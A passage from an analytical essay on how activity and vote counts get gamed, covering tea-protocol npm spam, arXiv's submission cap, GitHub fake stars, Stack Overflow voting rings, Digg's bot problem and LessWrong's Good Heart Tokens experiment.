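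Some editors may comply by doing useful work on other subjects, as the committee presumably hoped. Administrators could also punish padding as gaming, as they do with the 500 edits, but they would then have to read edits one by one again.

### Paying for packages

Max Howell, who created the programming tool Homebrew, devised the tea protocol to reward open-source developers, many of whom work unpaid, with a cryptocurrency token. People gaming the protocol could create everything it counted themselves, whereas people gaming Wikipedia have to work on pages that others watch.

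*Digital Detritus*, an investigation by the software security company Phylum, describes how the protocol scored projects. A developer registered a project containing a small file, tea.yaml, that named a cryptocurrency wallet. The protocol then analysed the dependencies among open-source projects (which packages need which others to run) and gave each project a score called teaRank. A package's score rose when other packages depended on it. Developers were to receive tokens in proportion to the value they provided.

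The number of packages that depend on a package is a reasonable proxy for its usefulness while nobody gets paid for having dependents. Programmers whose packages depend on another person's code inherit its bugs, so they have some reason to choose well. But on npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers share packages, anyone can publish a package that depends on their own. The spammers copied an existing package, gave it a random name, changed the necessary details and published it by script. They then published many more packages that listed it as a dependency, none of which had to do anything useful. One package, far-web3-neck, had 7,721 dependents. Phylum counted 13,375 npm packages registered with tea and another 53,513 that raised the scores of registered ones.

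npm normally received 500 to 1,000 new packages a day, but around the start of March 2024 the daily number peaked at more than seven times that level. DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* reports Phylum's later estimate that between 613,000 and 667,000 of the more than 890,000 new packages over six months of 2024 were tea spam, or roughly 70 per cent.

The campaign continued in 2025. *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) found over 150,000 tea-linked packages between 24 October and 12 November. These packages contained code that generated and published more packages, and some depended on one another in circles. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* adds that earlier reports had traced roughly 80,000 packages to 18 accounts. The published counts don't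 establish whether the spam was growing or shrinking, because Phylum and AWS counted in different ways. AWS compares its total with the 15,000 packages that another company reported in April 2024, but Phylum's figure for 2024 was about four times AWS's total.

All this began before the tokens were worth anything. In 2024 tea was still in a trial, where users collected points they might later be able to exchange. Even a small chance of payment was enough to motivate them, because publishing an extra package took almost no effort.

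Holmström's lecture applies the multitask model to this case, where the employer values only real work but the measure rises equally with real work and with manipulation. If a unit of real work is worth 1 and the burden of each activity grows with the square of the amount, the best reward is 0.5 per unit when faking is as hard as working, and about 0.01 when faking is a hundred times easier. In the second case, the person produces 100 fake units for each real one at any reward, so a higher reward mainly leads to more fakes. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where some branch managers, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts without their customers' knowledge.

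The lecture also argues that pay in proportion to output is harder to game than a bonus for reaching a target. A salesperson who has already hit this month's target, or has no hope of hitting it, will put off sales until next month, whereas a flat commission rewards every sale equally. This holds when people shift the timing of real work, but proportional pay is worse when they fake the work, because someone gaming Wikipedia's threshold can stop at the 500th edit, while a tea farmer earns more with every package.

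Much of the harm fell on other people, through the kind of damage to the underlying process that Campbell warned of. DevClass had earlier reported that strangers were sending meaningless proposed changes to popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub to pass as contributors. A maintainer of RubyGems, the equivalent registry for the Ruby language, said that such attempts diverted resources and undermined trust. Phylum worried that a real attack would be harder to notice among so much spam. Tea announced safeguards in February 2024, and its design included expert reviewers who would stake tokens on projects they vouched for. But as far as Phylum could see, spammers could review their own packages from another account and earn rewards for that too.

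### Capping the count: arXiv

Quotas can also cap activity. arXiv is a server where scientists post papers, usually before journal review, and volunteer moderators check each submission. Since 1 October 2026 it has limited each submitter to two papers a month.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's reasons for the cap. The time it took to write papers used to set a practical limit on how many people could submit, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice now looks like.

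In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4 per cent more than in September, or 1 per cent more per day, since October is a day longer. Submissions had been doubling in two years, which is about 3 per cent growth a month, so October's total shows no clear break from the earlier trend. The total might have been higher without the cap, and one month is too little data to tell.

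One reason for the small effect may be that the cap affects only people who submit more than two papers a month and doesn't limit how many people submit. The physics blogger telescoper (2026) noted that it applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, and expected co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting. By taking turns, five colleagues who write everything together can post ten papers a month.

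Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the cap, arguing that arXiv has limited the flow of science to what its volunteers have time for, when researchers using AI and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days. This seems a fair description of the rule, and Boboris more or less says the same. But moderators' time is scarce whatever the pace of research, and some rule has to divide it. A cap divides it equally, which is simple to apply but crude for a productive laboratory. It might also improve quality slightly. Rejected submissions count towards the cap, as Avasthi points out, so an author with three papers ready has a reason to hold back the weakest.

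arXiv's cap on submissions does not change why people want a long list of papers, because a hiring committee that counts publications will give as much credit for the next one as it did before October. An author at the limit can post papers elsewhere, send them straight to journals, or join more papers that other people submit. Even 24 papers a year is a long list. The workplace version of Stack Overflow limits the reward itself by capping the points a user can earn each day. For the same effect in science, committees would have to stop giving credit beyond some number of papers, and arXiv does not control that.

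### When a threshold still works

A threshold works when gaming it takes more effort than the privilege is worth to the person gaming it. Wikipedia's lowest threshold, ten edits and an account four days old, protects about 64,800 pages, mainly against vandalism. Ten half-minute edits take only five minutes, but the four-day wait may be enough to stop someone who wants to write a rude joke in an article, because they probably won't plan it that far ahead. That person would certainly not spend 4 hours making 500 edits, but someone who wants to shape how millions of readers see a war might readily do so.

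The work required for each day of access also depends on how long an account keeps its extended-confirmed status. If administrators catch the account a week after it gains that status, its owner has done about 36 minutes of work for each day of access and must start again with a new account. If they take a year, the figure is about 41 seconds. Faster detection therefore makes the 500-edit requirement a stronger barrier without requiring more of newcomers.

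Most honest users would have made their edits anyway, so the 83 hours don't burden them the way 4 hours of pointless edits burden a gamer. But they do have to wait before they can take part, typically about a year on Wikipedia. A high threshold is therefore reasonable where honest people reach it by doing what they came to do and nobody needs the privilege soon.

Automation can defeat activity thresholds. Once a script makes the edits, 5,000 take hardly more effort than 500, and no threshold is high enough to keep out people gaming the count without also keeping out people who edit by hand. The tea protocol had this problem from the start. Wikipedia comes closer to it whenever someone runs an undeclared script, and then it relies on the waiting period and on editors who notice the pattern.

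## Faked, traded and automated votes

Unlike edits, votes have to come from other accounts. People who want votes they haven't earned can open those accounts themselves, trade votes with others, or buy them. These votes look the same on the page as honest ones, so somebody has to examine the accounts behind them to find the fraud.

### The traces that each attack leaves

In a Sybil attack, one person controls many accounts and has to invent a history for each. That is tedious, so most of the accounts do little except vote. They may also share an internet address or device, which only the platform can see.

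Members of a voting ring are real people, and each account may look normal by itself. The ring is visible in the pattern between accounts, because a small group trades votes and interacts little with anyone else.

Vote sellers may open throwaway accounts that each vote once, or they may reuse the same accounts. The throwaway accounts look much like one person's extra accounts. On GitHub, users can give a project a star to show appreciation or to bookmark it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) describes merchants who sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, through their own websites, messaging apps and the Chinese shopping site Taobao. When a merchant promises quick delivery and reuses accounts across customers, dozens of accounts star the same unrelated projects within the same few weeks.

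| Attack | Who casts the votes | Trace in the data | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | One person through many accounts | Accounts that do little except vote, or that share an internet address | Giving the accounts other activity |
| Voting ring | Real people who vote for one another | Votes that go both ways within a small group | Voting for outsiders as well |
| Bought votes | Accounts that a seller controls or recruits | New accounts that vote once and go quiet, or the same accounts backing the same unrelated customers at about the same time | Slow delivery, or votes for popular posts as cover |

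The attacks overlap in practice. Some merchants use automated accounts, which amounts to a Sybil attack for hire, while others recruit real people. Users also swap stars on exchange sites, which are in effect voting rings open to strangers. Different attacks can also leave the same traces. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a case in which a Stack Overflow moderator found two accounts that only answered each other's questions and voted on each other's posts. The moderator assumed they were a ring, deleted one and suspended the other, but the data would look the same if one person had owned both.

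Theorists have proved limits on how well a scoring rule alone can resist extra accounts or coalitions, so platforms also try to detect fraud and cancel the fraudulent votes.

### Looking for rings on Stack Overflow

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues began with what members had written about fraud. In March 2018 they searched two of the network's discussion sites for "voting ring", found 8,551 posts, and read a random sample of 1,697. Only 74 described a method of fraud, and 204 discussed remedies.

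The preprint lists six kinds of fraud and the published version lists four. Four of the six raise the fraudster's own score. The first is the voting ring. In one example, students from a single university created dozens of accounts, posted bad questions, answered them with mostly plagiarised text and upvoted it all. The second is bounty gaming, in which an asker awards a bounty to a friend, or offers 50 points to draw attention to a poor question and earns back more than that in upvotes. The third is badge hunting. The site gives a badge for an answer that scores 20 or more on a question that scores −5 or less, so a group can downvote its own question and upvote its own answer. The fourth is making trivial edits. The other two, revenge voting and organised closing of someone's questions, hurt another member.

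The study calls voting rings the most prevalent kind of fraud because members mentioned them most often. But the researchers had searched for that phrase, so the ranking is weak evidence of which fraud is most common. They acknowledge that a search for "bounty gaming" might have found other posts.

They then wrote two algorithms to find suspects. Stack Overflow does not publish who cast which vote, so both rely on other public records.

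The first algorithm looks for groups. It takes every pair of members who have each answered at least one of the other's questions, 21,072 people in the data from September 2018, and draws one link for each answer. A standard procedure, the Louvain algorithm, then divides the network into clusters. It compares the links between two members with the number that chance would produce:

k₁ × k₂ / 2m

Two members would be expected to share k₁k₂/2m links by chance, where k₁ and k₂ are each member's total links and m is the number of links in the network. If two members have 13 links each, all with one another, and the network has about 50,000 links, the expected number is 13 × 13 / 100,000, or about 0.002. They actually share 13, so the procedure puts them in the same cluster.

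The algorithm keeps only clusters with no links to the rest of the network, then applies a further test. One version requires at least eight answers within the cluster, all within 24 hours of the question, and found 37 clusters with 111 members. Another requires at least ten answers, all accepted by the asker, and found 29 clusters with 69 members. A third looks for near-identical questions or answers. Honest members could also pass the first test. For example, two specialists in an obscure tool might answer each other's questions because hardly anyone else can.

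The second algorithm looks for individuals whose reputation jumps. It compares copies of the site's database three months apart and flags members whose gain exceeds the average by some large multiple of the average. The strictest multiple is 130, but the average gain was only about 15 points because most members earn almost nothing, so even this setting flags anyone who gained about 1,965 points in three months. At 10 points per upvote on an answer, that is roughly two upvotes a day, which a conscientious answerer could easily receive.

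### How far the site's enforcement confirms the suspects

Stack Overflow shows each member's reputation history, and the researchers used it to check their suspects. They counted a suspect as a probable fraud if the history contained either of two entries. "User was removed" means that someone who had voted on the member's posts no longer has an account. "Voting corrected" means that the site cancelled a run of votes from one person. Averaged over the settings they checked, 58 per cent of the first algorithm's suspects and 78 per cent of the second's had such an entry, which the study summarises as 60 to 80 per cent. The share for individual settings ranged from 41 to 87 per cent.

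Neither entry proves that the member cheated. People can ask the site to delete their accounts, and the site usually removes their votes too. It also cancels votes when an admirer upvotes everything a member has written, or when an opponent downvotes it all in revenge. A victim of revenge voting can have the same entry as a member of a voting ring.

The second algorithm selects people with many votes, who are more likely to have lost at least one. Its probable frauds had an average reputation of 19,190 and had lost an average of 147 points, less than 1 per cent. If 19,000 points came from 1,900 upvotes, and one voter in a thousand later left the site for reasons unrelated to fraud, about 85 per cent of such members would have had a vote removed without any cheating. For members with 50 upvotes, the figure would be about 5 per cent. The true rate of departures is unknown, but the second algorithm's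 high score could come largely from this effect.

The researchers also report a confirmed rate of only 7 per cent among members who gained more than the average. The comparison is inconclusive because they checked three months of those members' records but downloaded the suspects' entire histories.

The evidence for the first algorithm is stronger. Its probable frauds had lost more points (260 on average) from much smaller totals (5,501). In 54 per cent of the clusters whose members answered one another within a day, every member had lost points, and in 81 per cent at least one had. A whole isolated group is unlikely to lose points because unrelated users closed their accounts, but if one member of a group of friends closes an account, the others lose that person's votes.

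Errors in the other direction are also likely. Stack Overflow deletes the worst offenders, so they can't appear among the suspects, and a ring that the site never noticed counts as a false alarm. The 60 to 80 per cent measures how often the algorithms' results match the site's records of cancelled votes. Since neither side knew the other's methods, the match is some evidence that the first algorithm finds real rings, but the figure isn't the share of suspects who were guilty.

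Punishment also depended on what else a ring member had contributed. A moderator who broke up one ring in 2016 deleted an account that had contributed little except coordinated votes. Friends who had contributed more received a strong warning, and staff cancelled their votes. This kept useful members on the site, but it also means that an established member risks much less than a newcomer by joining a ring.

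### Stars for sale on GitHub

GitHub is a better place to study vote fraud because an archive of its public activity records every star, along with the account that gave it and the time. Hao He and colleagues built a tool called StarScout to search the 326 million stars recorded in the archive from July 2019 to December 2024.

One of the two patterns StarScout looks for is the low-activity signature. An account has this signature if it starred a single repository, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and never did anything else. Some people try GitHub once and give up, so StarScout counts such accounts only when the number that starred the same repository is at least 50, which is the usual minimum order from a merchant.

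The lockstep signature catches accounts that sellers use repeatedly. It requires a group of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories, where each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within some 30-day period, which can differ between repositories. An honest group could match by chance on one popular project but is unlikely to match on ten. Finding every such group in a network this size is computationally infeasible, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, a method that Facebook had used against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one repository and expands the group step by step, and it can miss groups.

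The two searches found about six million suspicious stars, roughly five million of them through lockstep. But fake accounts also star famous projects as camouflage, and the owners of those projects have done nothing wrong. The researchers therefore kept a repository only if fakes made up more than 10 per cent of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's total. This left 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns, involving about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars, or about 205 stars per campaign.

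He and colleagues checked the tool in two ways that avoided buying stars, which would have funded the sellers. First, they ran it on a malware network that other investigators had already exposed, and it found 81 per cent of the repositories and 76 per cent of the accounts. Second, they checked which of the suspects still existed in January 2025. By then, 90 per cent of the suspected repositories had gone, against 5 per cent of a random sample with at least 50 stars, and 57 per cent of the suspected accounts had gone, against 3.5 per cent. A disappearance is only indirect evidence of fake stars, because GitHub may have removed a repository for malware or piracy without considering its stars. It is still much stronger evidence than the Stack Overflow check provided, because the comparison sample shows how rarely ordinary projects disappear. He and colleagues warn that their evidence is not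 enough to punish anyone. Even if 99 per cent of their suspects were guilty, more than 180 repositories would be wrongly suspected.

Fake starring grew from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, about 3,500 repositories had suspected fake-star campaigns, or 16.7 per cent of all those that gained at least 50 stars that month. Fake stars made up only about 1.2 per cent of all stars over the whole period, but a modest purchase is enough to put an unknown project among the few that attract notice.

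### Why people buy stars that stop working

He and colleagues also tested whether bought stars attract real ones. They followed repositories month by month and estimated how new real stars depended on earlier real and fake ones. Their main model compares each repository with itself over time, so fixed differences between good and bad projects don't affect the estimate.

The estimates imply that a project that doubles its fake stars in one month can expect about 5 per cent more real stars the next month and 2 per cent more the month after. Doubling its real stars goes with about 29 per cent more real stars the next month. Older fake stars seem to hurt, and doubling their total goes with about 3 per cent fewer new real stars.

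The brief rise in this result is easier to trust than the later decline. An inexperienced maintainer might buy stars and also neglect the project, and the neglect would cause the decline. A launch that combined bought stars with real publicity would also produce a brief rise and a fall. He and colleagues discuss the first possibility and present their result as initial evidence.

Even if the result is exactly right, it gives most buyers no reason to stop. The model measures success in real stars from other programmers, but many buyers have other goals. Startups buy stars because some venture capitalists use them to judge whether an open-source product is viable, and a startup that gets its investment within two months has what it paid for. Some developers inflate their projects' star counts to impress employers. These buyers need a high total only when an investor or employer looks at the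 page.

Losing real stars after two months doesn't matter to criminals, who need even less time. About 84 per cent of the suspected repositories were active for fewer than ten days. The deleted ones often had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were bait for malware. One repository that was still online had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. It was presented as a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

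GitHub sometimes removed fake stars but left up the repositories they promoted. Hao He and colleagues found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but could still be downloaded. They reported 130 phishing repositories to GitHub, and all were gone by August 2025.

The legitimate projects in the sample seem to have gained little lasting benefit from their stars. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared on GitHub's trending page, though the researchers could check only five programming languages. Another 229 had published packages in public registries, but 70 per cent of those packages had no other package depending on them.

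### Digg's two months

Digg began letting users vote links up a public page in 2004, and for a time it was among the best-known sites of its kind. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. The new version opened to the public on 14 January 2026, promising discovery "built by communities, not by algorithms", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Old Internet Hero Digg Reawakens, Betting on AI to Win Users Back* (2026). Users joined communities, posted links and "dugg" the ones they liked.

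Digg had expected fake accounts. According to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, it planned to combine several signs that a user was genuine, and perhaps to ask people to prove they owned a product before joining certain communities. On 13 March it closed the site. Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), a letter from the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "an unprecedented bot problem". Mezzell wrote that Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but "none of it was enough". He argued that Digg lost the foundation of a community site once it could no longer trust that votes and comments were real.

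Mezzell gave a second reason in the letter, writing that Digg had underestimated the pull of existing platforms and how hard it is to get people to move and bring their communities with them. Digg mentioned only this kind of problem on X that day, writing, "We just haven't found the right product-market fit yet," in a post quoted by the Daily Dot. Singh's Reuters report gave both reasons.

The letter gives neither the number of real users Digg had nor the share of votes that were fake, so outsiders cannot easily tell which mattered more. A company has some reason to prefer blaming bots, since that puts the fault on outsiders. Other voting sites also have bots and stay open. Chris Messina wrote on Product Hunt, where users vote on new products, that the site's team works on the same problem every day. He credited the site's survival since 2014 to a consistent purpose and audience. A beta user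 who writes for the blog Set Side B accepted that bots produce many of the posts online but objected that most people on the web are readers.

Digg's bots and its lack of users probably made each other worse. If a link needs 2,000 real votes to reach the top of an established site, 50 bots hardly affect the ranking. On a new site where 20 votes are enough, the same 50 bots can determine what everyone sees. Bad rankings then drive away some of the real users, which gives the bots' votes even more weight. Digg might have survived the bots if it had been popular, but without enough users it would have struggled even if there had been no bots.

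By May 2026 Digg had returned with Rose as chief executive and a different design. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* describes a site that gathers AI news by following 1,000 researchers, investors and journalists, whom Digg chose from the network of connections on X. Thousands of new bot accounts could not vote directly on such a list. But with this design Digg also doesn't have to persuade communities to leave Reddit, so it would be a sensible response to either problem. Rose did not explain how the new site would keep bots out. Because Digg took the list from X, anyone who wants influence on Digg has a motive to manipulate their connections on X.

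### What a vote is worth elsewhere

The bots reached Digg within hours of its opening, when a high score there would have impressed almost no one. The spammers wanted better search rankings. According to the letter, they had noticed that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority", meaning that Google's search engine still gave weight to links from the old site. A spammer could therefore profit from a post even if nobody on Digg read it.

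GitHub gives the owner of a starred project few privileges, and the rest of a star's value comes from investors, employers and careless downloaders. This helps to explain why fraud can surge even when a platform's own rules stay the same. Of the suspected repositories that still existed and that He and colleagues read and classified, 17 per cent concerned AI and 13 per cent blockchain, both fields that attract a lot of money.

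The motive is less clear on Stack Overflow, where employers may value a high reputation but the site also rewards it with power. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a complaint that a senior member placed bounties on three questions to reward a junior member's existing answers and help the junior member reach the score needed for moderation privileges. Revenge voting does not raise the voter's score. The researchers did not ask any fraudsters about their motives, so the study cannot show how much of the fraud was for jobs and how much was for power on the site.

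A platform can do little to reduce the value a count has outside the platform, but the people who rely on the count can do more. Hao He and colleagues advise against using stars alone for important decisions and suggest that GitHub show signs of real use or give more weight to stars from active accounts. The software company Socket, which collaborated on the study, now warns customers whose software includes a component with a history of fake stars. It raised an alert for 283 of about two million customer inventories of software components, so few businesses had adopted such a component.

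Counting the packages that depend on a project would currently separate most of the fakes from the widely used projects. This would probably work less well if investors began to rely on it, since tea's spammers easily created thousands of dependents by script.

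## Genuine votes when votes are rewarded

A vote count can become a worse measure of merit even when every voter is a real person voting honestly. People who want votes change what they produce, others stop taking part, and the count then reflects what the remaining voters like among what is available. In April 2022 LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, tried paying its members a dollar for every point their writing earned.

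### A dollar a point

LessWrong published the announcement, *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)*, on 1 April 2022. "Good Heart" is a pun on Goodhart. Much of the text is parody, including the argument that posts with more karma have so far been better, so the trend should continue once the site pays for karma.

But the rules were serious. Only new posts and comments earned tokens, and votes from new accounts or for one's own work did not count. A member needed at least 25 tokens to get paid, and the cap was 600. A leaderboard at the top of the site showed who had earned the most.

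Excluding new accounts stopped the easiest fraud but could not stop existing members from trading votes. On the first day the moderators announced, in mock horror, that they had caught a voting ring of three accounts, one of which had "evil sock puppet" in its name. They seized the tokens and fined each account 1,000. One member, writing as his own lawyer, objected that the fine was about five times what any writer had earned so far. A moderator then reset the two members' totals to what their top-level posts had earned, minus 50, which left one with −22 tokens and the other with 114.

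The member left with 114, johnswentworth, also published an essay about college costs that day. The essay has 368 points in the list of posts surrounding *Taking Good Heart Tokens Seriously, So Help Me God*, another post from that week, so the same person joined a partly joking fraud and wrote something that readers valued highly.

Other members asked for votes openly. In *Good Heart Donation Lottery*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2022) invited readers to upvote the post and promised the proceeds to a charity. Readers could nominate charities in the replies, and a random draw weighted by each reply's votes would pick the winner. The upvoters weren't cheating, since they presumably wanted a charity to have the money, but their votes had nothing to do with the quality of the post.

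On 2 April the organiser, Ben Pace, extended the scheme to the end of 7 April and banned voting rings and fundraising. Later that day he made each point on a post worth three tokens, compared with one for a point on a comment. He had first proposed four tokens for a point on a post. According to Seidoh Worley, the cap rose to 1,000.

Pace explained why he wanted to offer the money for only a week. On the first day, regular members had written well, and some had published old drafts. He hoped a short, strong incentive would get more people to write the post they had been thinking about. Over months or years, he expected the money to make the site worse by attracting people with other motives, including among the voters. He also expected to spend much of his life catching cheats.

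His worry about the voters applies even if nobody cheats. If people joined LessWrong for the money, they could vote for exactly what they liked, and the count would accurately reflect the tastes of a different crowd. Writers can respond to a reward within hours, but the membership changes over months. A week's trial can therefore show something about what existing members write when votes earn money, but almost nothing about who would be voting a year later.

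### How a top earner chose what to write

Near the end of the week Seidoh Worley, who was then fourth on the leaderboard and had been as high as third, described how he had got there. He had promised the lottery at least $1,000 whatever happened, so every token he earned reduced what he would have to pay out of his own pocket. He spent one or two hours on each post and wrote about things he already knew well, mostly his day job in software engineering. He avoided controversial topics. He also avoided specialist ones, such as AI safety and Zen, because he thought people seldom upvote what they don't understand. He posted every day, linked back to his earlier posts, and published a second post if the first did badly.

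He saw this as giving readers what they wanted, and it is hard to call it cheating. He estimated that his posts usually got 10 to 20 upvotes, so at three tokens per point, one or two hours of work earned him roughly $30 to $60. He concluded that he should set a much lower bar for posting and that careful editing added little.

A flat price per point encourages quick posts. One commenter under the announcement argued that a post with 200 karma takes more than twice as much work as one with 100, and is worth more than twice as much. Suppose work grows with the square of the votes and a 15-point post takes an hour and a half. A 60-point post then takes 24 hours. At $3 a point, the 15-point post pays $30 an hour and the 60-point post $7.50, so a writer who wants to earn the most per hour writes many short posts, even if readers would gain more from one long one.

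*5 Tips for Good Hearting* discussed splitting an idea into several posts. LessWrong allowed five active posts a day, but an author could move one back to drafts and publish another in its place. Under the announcement, a member with many drafts reported doing this, replacing their least popular post with a better one.

A simple identity helps to separate what these tactics change. Ignoring the fact that some members' votes count for more than others', a post's score is

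V = R × a × (u − d)

where R is the number of readers, a is the share of them who vote, and u and d are the shares of those votes that go up and down. The merit of the post mainly affects u and d. Seidoh Worley's daily posting and links raised R, his broad topics raised both R and a, and avoiding controversy kept d low. He could do all of this without writing a better post.

Whether R and a should count depends on what the score is for. A clear introduction that helps a thousand beginners may do more good than a technical post that helps ten specialists, so it makes sense to reward a large audience when choosing what to display on a front page. But audience size is a poor guide to whose judgement to trust on a technical question.

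### Who wrote more and who went quiet

Several members said the money had influenced their posting. One published a year-old draft and planned to write another post they had been thinking about for months. Another had been tempted to publish drafts before they were ready, and said the extension was a reason to spend a few days working on them. One reader reported struggling to keep up with so much excellent writing, but another complained that the scheme had encouraged a lot of bad posts. One member expected to make about $70 in a day but did not think they had created nearly that much value. They said regular payment would lead them to spend several hours a week on better posts.

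Others wrote less. Some felt awkward about commenting because they didn't want to seem to be after money, or feared that voters looking for cheats would treat them harshly. One said that downvoting an unclear comment now felt like taking money from its author. A pseudonymous member stopped taking part for the rest of the week, objecting that a vote used to mean "more people should see this" and now meant "this person should get more money", which might discourage readers from upvoting a good comment by someone they disliked. They also predicted that people with a good reputation would stop making risky comments.

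The pseudonymous member's first objection, however, was to the policing of votes. Pace had said that moderators would check the votes for suspicious patterns, and the member feared exposure. Another member, who liked to browse the pages of people they had had good conversations with, pointed out that two people with this habit would look like a voting ring. Pace replied that moderators had always monitored anonymised votes and rarely looked up identities. Still, the measures that protected the count from fraud drove away some honest members, and a more valuable prize would have required stricter checks.

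The comments suggest that the scheme drew in people who had posts to write and put off people who mainly comment, so the mix of writing on the site changed while the votes stayed sincere. This is weak evidence of how large the effect was, because LessWrong had no comparison group, the people who described their reactions chose to do so, and some members ignored the scheme because they thought it was an April Fools' joke. One commenter thought the leaderboard motivated people more than the money.

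The prize in Good Heart Week was also money, which leaves the site once a member collects it. Voting power or moderation rights would affect later votes, so a lasting reward of that kind could probably change a community more than Good Heart Week did.

### Posts that everyone can judge

The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. It paid nothing for karma, yet its scores favoured broad topics in the way Seidoh Worley's strategy assumed. The team that runs the forum found that the ten posts with the most karma in 2022 were all about the movement itself, although such posts had received less than a third of all karma.

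The team attributed this to differences in who feels able to vote on a post. Specialists in animal welfare, forecasting and global health read different technical posts, but all of them have opinions about the community they share. In the team's example, an author writes about a problem with randomised trials and gets a little appreciation, then writes a quick post about the forum's font and gets a lot of karma.

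Suppose 400 people read the post on trials, 5 per cent of them vote, and 95 per cent of the votes are positive. By the identity above, its score is 20 × 0.90 = 18. If 1,200 people read the post about the font, 15 per cent vote and only 65 per cent of the votes are positive, its score is 180 × 0.30 = 54. The post about the font scores three times as high, though readers liked the post on trials far more. A commenter made the related point that a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes scores the same as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

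The effects can compound because high-scoring posts stay on the front page longer. Authors who notice what earns karma may conclude that the community cares more about its own affairs than about the problems it exists to solve, and some will write more about those affairs as a result. Newcomers who judge the forum by its top posts get the same impression.

Readers disagreed about whether this was a fault. One argued that ordinary readers can rely on a high score as a sign that a post is interesting and accessible, because bad posts seldom score well. A low score is unreliable on this view, because good specialist posts often score poorly. Another reader questioned the team's right to decide which posts mattered. A team member answered that karma there mainly serves to order the front page, so it need not match importance exactly. That is a fair defence of karma as a guide to reading, but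 it would not justify giving people more say in technical disputes because they had written popular posts on other subjects, such as fonts.

The team was more than 90 per cent sure it would do something, and considered a separate section for community posts and a clearer name for the list of "top" posts. Readers suggested discounting karma on community posts, or scoring each post against others on the same topic. Under either idea, a post's label would affect its score, so authors would have a reason to mislabel their work. One reader who proposed scoring by topic thought the problem would be mild, since anyone could add a missing label.

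Counting votes is still better than counting readers. LessWrong members reconsider older posts in an annual review, and an administrator of the site wrote that the most-viewed post from every year reviewed had failed to pass. One of the site's twenty most-viewed posts was a bad joke about a man with an orange for a head.

### Reputation and expertise on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, a popular question can earn far more reputation than most answers do. Other researchers had used total reputation as a measure of expertise, and Wang, German and colleagues examined whether it was a good one in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?* They used the site's data from March 2017 to trace where the points of 93,053 members had come from. Each member had at least 1,000 points and had belonged to the site for more than a year.

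Of these members, 78.5 per cent had earned most of their points from upvotes on answers and 13.8 per cent from asking questions. In a separate sample of 50,000 members with between 100 and 1,000 points, 22 per cent had earned most of their points by asking questions. One member had 38,202 points, 89 per cent of them from a single question with 6,808 upvotes. Members need only 10,000 points to vote to delete questions.

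Answers also earn very unequal numbers of points. For the median member, 35 per cent of answers earned nothing and 62 per cent earned no more than 10 points, the value of one upvote. The member's best answer supplied 12 per cent of all their points, and the best five supplied 29 per cent. A handful of answers therefore matter far more than the rest, though one lucky answer does not usually account for most of a member's total.

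The share of members' points that came from answers rose with reputation up to about 40,000 points and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues infer that reputation is a more reliable sign of expertise among the highest scorers than among other members, which somewhat contradicts the worry that the highest scorers are a different kind of member. But the study did not test anyone's knowledge, and somebody who answers thousands of easy questions would also get nearly all their points from answers.

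Asking questions could even be a better qualification for some powers. A member whose questions are clear and attract many readers probably knows something about which questions the site should keep open.

The points for an upvote on a question have also changed, from 5 in 2017 to 10 now, the same as for an upvote on an answer. Under the old rate, a member with 200 upvotes on questions and 150 on answers had 2,500 points, 1,000 of them (40 per cent) from asking. Under the new rate, the same member has 3,500 points, 2,000 of them (57 per cent) from asking. The votes and the member's expertise are the same, but the extra 1,000 points could carry the member over a threshold.

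Wang and colleagues propose a v-index, modelled on the h-index for scientists, to reduce the effect of single popular answers. A member has an index of v if v of their answers have at least v upvotes each, so one answer with 28,000 upvotes raises the index by at most one. The index correlates at 0.80 with a member's total upvotes and at 0.63 with their number of answers, so it would rank members somewhat differently from reputation.

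It would still favor people who write for a large audience. If only five people read answers about an obscure tool, the world's best expert on that tool cannot get an index above five from those answers, while a competent author of beginners' answers may reach 30.

### The first vote

Sincere voters also influence one another. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor took about 101,000 new comments on a social news site, randomly gave some a first upvote and others a first downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the votes were assigned at random, any later difference in scores must have come from those first votes.

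When a comment started with an upvote, the next person to see it was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. Other readers mostly corrected the scores of comments that started with a downvote. The effect of a starting upvote varied by topic.

Only errors in a comment's favour therefore lasted. Members whose friends or followers vote first benefit from this on everything they write, even if each of those early votes is sincere. If the same 25 per cent gain applied to every post on a site with a threshold of 10,000 points, these members would reach it with work that would otherwise have earned 8,000. This is a generous reading of the experiment, because the gain is only one point for a comment that would have scored four, and the advantage may shrink once a post has hundreds of votes.

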